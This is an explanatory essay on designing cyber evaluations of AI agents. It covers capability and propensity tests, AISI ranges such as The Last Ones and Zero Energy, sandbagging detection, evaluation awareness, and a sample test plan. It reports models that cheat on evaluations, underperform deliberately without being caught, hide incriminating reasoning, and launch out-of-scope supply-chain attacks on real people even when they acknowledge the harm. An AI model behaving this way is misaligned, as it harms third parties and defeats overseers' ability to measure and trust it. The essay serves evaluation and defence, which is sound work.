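A test of an AI agent can measure its capability, which is what it can do when it tries, or its propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has the choice. OpenAI's agents revealed both at Hugging Face, a real victim. A tester who wants to measure them safely needs a different kind of decoy for each.

A capability test measures whether a model can break into real systems, so the target has to be as secure as a real system, but it doesn't have to look like one. A model that breaks into fully updated servers has the skill even if every file on them is labelled "test". A propensity test measures whether a model will attack when it has the chance. The model has to take the target for a real system, because it may attack a machine it would otherwise leave alone if it thinks nobody can get hurt. An easy target is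 better for this test, since a model that leaves a hard one alone may lack the skill to break in.

Capability tests also need a convincing target if the model might sandbag, meaning deliberately do worse than it can. A working exploit still demonstrates ability, but a failure may be deliberate if the model recognised the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when tests pushed Astra to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform without being caught. This is evidence that Astra can sandbag, but much weaker evidence that it would do so unprompted. In late 2025, AISI tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging on models that a separate team had trained to underperform. The auditors could not reliably identify those models, partly because a sandbagging model can behave just like a weaker one.

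Successes also need checking, because the model may have cheated. AISI defines cheating as taking an out-of-scope or prohibited action to reach a task's goal. For example, a model that steals the flag from the scoring program has shown some skill, but not the one the tester wanted to measure. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested tried to cheat at least some of the time in cyber evaluations, and that GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of tests.

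### The Last Ones and Zero Energy

Most capture-the-flag exercises test one skill at a time. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explained that AISI started building its own cyber ranges because these exercises are also too simple and poorly represent defensive monitoring. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a company network. An attack on it takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling all of it, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them.

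AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model processes, and Mythos Preview was still improving at that limit.

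The table adds later results. Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, and Zero Energy is AISI's hardest range so far.

| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5, first test | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
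| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The GPT-5.5 figure comes from *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* (Digital Watch). The comparison of the two Mythos versions comes from *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* (The Decoder), and the Cooling Tower result comes from *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (Help Net Security).

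Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish a range, but too few to rank models that finish only some of the time. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a 45% chance of finishing on each attempt, their success counts would still differ by three or more in about a quarter of comparisons with ten attempts per version.

Completion counts can also make progress look more sudden than it is. If a model succeeds at each step with probability q, it finishes all 32 steps with probability q³². At q = 90%, it finishes only about 3% of the time. At 96.3% it finishes 30% of the time, and at 98.4%, 60%. AISI usefully reports the average number of completed steps as well, which shows progress earlier.

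The Last Ones has no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model is not penalized for setting off an alarm. If each step carried a 5% chance of an alarm that led defenders to throw the intruder out, an attacker would get through 32 steps unnoticed about 19% of the time. A model that finishes 30% of undefended attempts would then finish about 6% of defended ones. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

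AISI describes its ranges as networks of hosts, services and vulnerabilities, so ordinary users are missing too. It's hard to tell whether this helps the attacker or the defender. The attacker can't trick anyone into opening an attachment or hide in everyday traffic. But there are also no users who might notice a computer behaving oddly.

Zero Energy, published in December 2026, removes some of these limits. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security. The servers encrypt or sign internal traffic and run automated protection against malicious programs. The designers planted no route for the attacker, so the two Astra models had to devise their own techniques. The Last Ones did have a planted route, which meant that an odd file was probably there for a reason. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened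 cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

The range still had no security staff to respond to alarms, no real users and no cloud services. AISI had also switched off one of Windows' password protections because it didn't work well on the range's virtual machines. A mistake in the router's settings let the models fake connections from inside the network, so they never had to break into the outward-facing servers. According to Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, AISI calls this a position of "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what the models can do once inside a well-secured network, but little evidence of how they would get in.

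Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI sees the results as showing the models' minimum capabilities. The NCSC, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, warns that the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. These statements are compatible, because a bigger budget or a better harness might improve the results on this network, but neither would show how the models cope with people trying to stop them.

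### The September simulation

After agents in one of its own tests targeted real people, AISI wanted to know how often models would do this. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put models in simulated cyber tests and gave them a chance to leave the permitted network. A supply-chain attack reaches a target by corrupting software the target uses.

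The researchers had an LLM write 100 scenarios. In each, the model being tested faced a difficult target, earlier attempts had failed, and the internet connection seemed to have been left on by accident. Most scenarios opened with a summary of the failed attempts, as if the model had been working for hours. The model could not reach a real network, and another LLM, usually Claude Opus 5, made up the result of every command, much as in an LLM honeypot. The researchers ran each scenario five times, for up to 200 turns, with the filters against hacking switched off.

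Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside open-source project in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but AISI tested it on fewer scenarios. Some runs ended while the model was still trying to open an account under a false identity, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

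Much of this depended on how clearly the instructions set the limits. The original instructions listed the permitted parts of the network but did not explicitly exclude everything else. In the ten scenarios that had drawn the most attacks in early testing, Astra took unsanctioned actions in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the line "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope", it did so in 4 of 49 runs.

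In those ten scenarios, Astra also asked its operator for permission in 82% of runs. It always received the same automated reply, which told it to proceed using its best judgement, and it treated this as permission in 44% of runs. The two older models never asked.

The 29.2% isn't an estimate of what Astra does in ordinary use. The researchers used an LLM to write the scenarios and told it which situations were likely to provoke such attacks, and OpenAI's usual filters would probably have blocked many of them. The comparison between models should be more reliable, but OpenAI's system card ranks them the other way round, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

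Both results could be right. Coding tasks rarely give a model both an impossible target and an open internet connection, so Astra may behave better than Sol in general but worse in that situation. Astra may also have noticed more often that AISI's maintainers and websites were fake.

### How suspicion changes the result

Evaluation awareness can raise or lower the attack rate. A model that thinks the victims are simulated has less reason to hold back, and Souly and colleagues believe this may have driven some of Astra's attacks. But a model that thinks somebody is testing its conduct has a reason to behave well. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, found that suspecting such a test generally stopped models from attacking. They think this may partly explain why Claude Opus 5.5 did better than earlier Claude models.

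If a is the share of runs in which the model is suspicious, s its attack rate in those runs and r its rate in the others, then

observed rate = as + (1 − a)r

Suppose Astra suspected that the environment was a decoy in half of the runs. If it attacked in 50% of those runs because it thought nobody could get hurt, it attacked in only 8.4% of the rest. If it attacked in 5% of them because it was behaving more carefully than usual, it attacked in 53.4% of the rest. Both cases give an overall attack rate of 29.2%, so the tester needs to measure suspicion to tell them apart.

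The easiest way to measure whether a model suspects a test is to count the runs in which it writes in its reasoning that it may be in one. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported such remarks in about 13% of transcripts from an automated audit. OpenAI counts a related behaviour, verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how somebody will grade or monitor it. These counts miss any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. That may be a growing problem, since OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. Stated suspicions can also be mistaken. Astra correctly spotted a bug in a simulated CAPTCHA, but wrongly reported an error in a file's fingerprint after miscounting the characters.

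A tester can also question the model directly. Järviniemi and colleagues took a run from AISI's July incident and stopped it as Mythos 5 was about to submit malicious code to a real programmer's project. They added up to 16 pieces of information to the model's notes indicating that the programmer was a real person unconnected with the test, then either let the model continue in a simulation or questioned it.

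After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the notes also had a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would do harm. When the researchers asked only whether the programmer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with an attack included reasoning about real harm. A model's answer to a direct question is therefore poor evidence of what it will do, or even of what it considers while working. The researchers left Astra out because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the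 results.

Another method is to show a model transcripts of tests and of real use and ask it to tell them apart. Needham, Edkins and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), with 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Given one test and one real transcript chosen at random, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better on transcripts of agents at work than on chats. These models are now old, so current ones may well do better. This method measures whether a model can recognise a test when asked to look for one, but during a long attack a model may never consider whether it is being tested.

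Researchers with access to a model's internals can look for signs that it suspects a test, even if its output doesn't mention one. They compare the model's activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, find the pattern that distinguishes the two, and check whether that pattern appears during a run. They can also suppress the pattern and see whether the model's behaviour changes. When Anthropic suppressed such patterns in Sonnet 4.5, misbehaviour became moderately more common in some tests.

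It's hard to know whether such a pattern represents suspicion or something that accompanies it, such as the tidy formatting of test prompts. Hua, Qin and colleagues addressed this problem in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act Like They Are Deployed* (2025) by training a model to write code in a particular style only when it believed it was in a test. Suppressing the pattern made the model write as it did outside tests, even when the prompt contained a cue that it was in one. This is good evidence that the method can work, but the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model themselves. Suspicion that arises in ordinary training may be harder to find, and outside testers often lack the access they need to look for it.

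### Choosing a target

The best target depends on what the tester wants to learn.

| Target | As a test of capability | As a test of propensity |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted decoy | Poor; it can record an attempt but not whether the attempt would work | Fair for a single choice, such as using a honeytoken; poor for long runs |
| LLM-simulated target | Poor; the LLM decides whether an attack succeeds | Good for covering many situations without danger to anyone, if the model doesn't notice mistakes |
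| Copy of real software | Good for finding and using flaws in that software | Fair; the software is real but its surroundings may look empty |
| Full range | Best for long attacks across several machines | Good if it looks lived-in, but expensive to vary |

An LLM-simulated target can report a success that real software would not allow. Suppose an agent sends a slightly faulty attack on a database. A real server would return an error, but the LLM was trained on many accounts of similar attacks that worked, so it may print a list of customers. It could also reject a new kind of attack that would have worked on a real server. For this reason, *Honeyval* measured its agents' hacking skill on real applications.

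Invented results are less of a problem in a propensity test, which measures what the model tries to do, but they still have to be believable. Souly and colleagues gave the simulating LLM ordinary programs for calculations it got wrong, and let it redo a reply when the tested model had noticed a mistake. Their figures for each stage of the attack depend partly on the simulation, since the simulating LLM decided whether the tested model got past a CAPTCHA.

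A tester who uses a copy of real software can discover abilities that nobody planned for. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra found several previously unknown flaws in real products, including widely deployed software. No imitation of those products could have contained these flaws. Astra left most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges unsolved and solved none of the hardest.

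### A test plan

Suppose a company wants to sell a model that looks for weaknesses in customers' networks, and it wants to test two claims about the model. The first is that the model can take control of a network of ten well-maintained servers within 24 hours, starting with an ordinary employee's password. The second is that the model leaves alone any machine its instructions exclude, even when it is stuck.

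The company tests each claim on a separate target, with 60 runs per claim. For the capability test, it builds the ten servers from real software, with one realistic mistake in the settings, and stores a new random secret on the main server for each run. For the propensity test, it corrects the mistake so that the model will probably get stuck. It also adds an eleventh machine with a flaw that is easy to exploit. This machine appears to belong to a payroll firm, and the instructions exclude it by name.

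All the machines, including the payroll firm's, are on a closed network with every tool already installed. The company checks this before each run and records everything from outside the virtual machines.

The plan needs controls on real software. A human tester first takes over the ten servers through the faulty setting to confirm that the task is possible and that the scoring program records a success. The company also does ten extra runs in which the instructions allow an attack on the payroll machine. If the model can't break in even then, the fact that it left the machine alone when it lacked permission isn't evidence of restraint.

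To check how realistic the range is, the company has an older model list the software on 20 of its real networks and on 20 versions of the range. It then gives the model under test the 40 transcripts and asks which are real. If the model gets 36 right, it can clearly tell the range from a real network. If it gets 21 right, it may be guessing, but 40 transcripts are too few to exclude a true accuracy of about two thirds. The lowest possible error (see the section on measuring decoys) could also be lower than this model's. The company therefore also reads the model's reasoning during the runs for signs that it suspects the range is not real.

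Agents may find clues that the company hasn't thought of. AISI once put an agent in a closed environment on its research platform and tried to hide where it was, but the agent still identified the institute by name and worked out who a human operator was.

| Outcome | Conclusion allowed |
|---|---|
| The model takes over the ten servers in 12 of 60 runs, without cheating | It can do this on such a network when nobody is defending it |
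| It never takes them over | With this harness and budget its success rate is probably below 5%, if it was trying |
| It attacks the payroll machine in 6 runs and shows no suspicion | It sometimes ignores explicit limits when stuck, and probably would on a customer's network |
| It attacks, but writes that the payroll firm is simulated | It ignores explicit limits in tests; its rate on real networks is unknown |
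| It never attacks, shows no suspicion, and can break in when allowed | Its attack rate in this situation is probably below 5% |
| It never attacks, but recognises the range | Almost nothing about its behaviour on real networks |

The company shouldn't dismiss an attack just because the model called the payroll firm simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence, because some models claim to be in a simulation even when they are in real use. Mythos 5 did so in July on very poor grounds. It inferred that the programmer was an AI agent from a settings file for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants.

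If the model never takes over the servers, the company can check for sandbagging by training the model on a few worked solutions and repeating the test. A sharp improvement would suggest that the model had been holding back, although the training might also have taught it something new.

The 5% limits come from the number of runs. If the model attacked with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no attacks in n runs would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5% when p is 5% and n is 60. Sixty runs without an attack therefore can't rule out 500 attacks in 10,000 jobs for customers. To lower the limit to one in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 runs without an attack. At $168 per run, which is what GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost on Zero Energy, that would come to about $500,000. A firewall that blocks excluded machines would be a much cheaper way to protect the customers.
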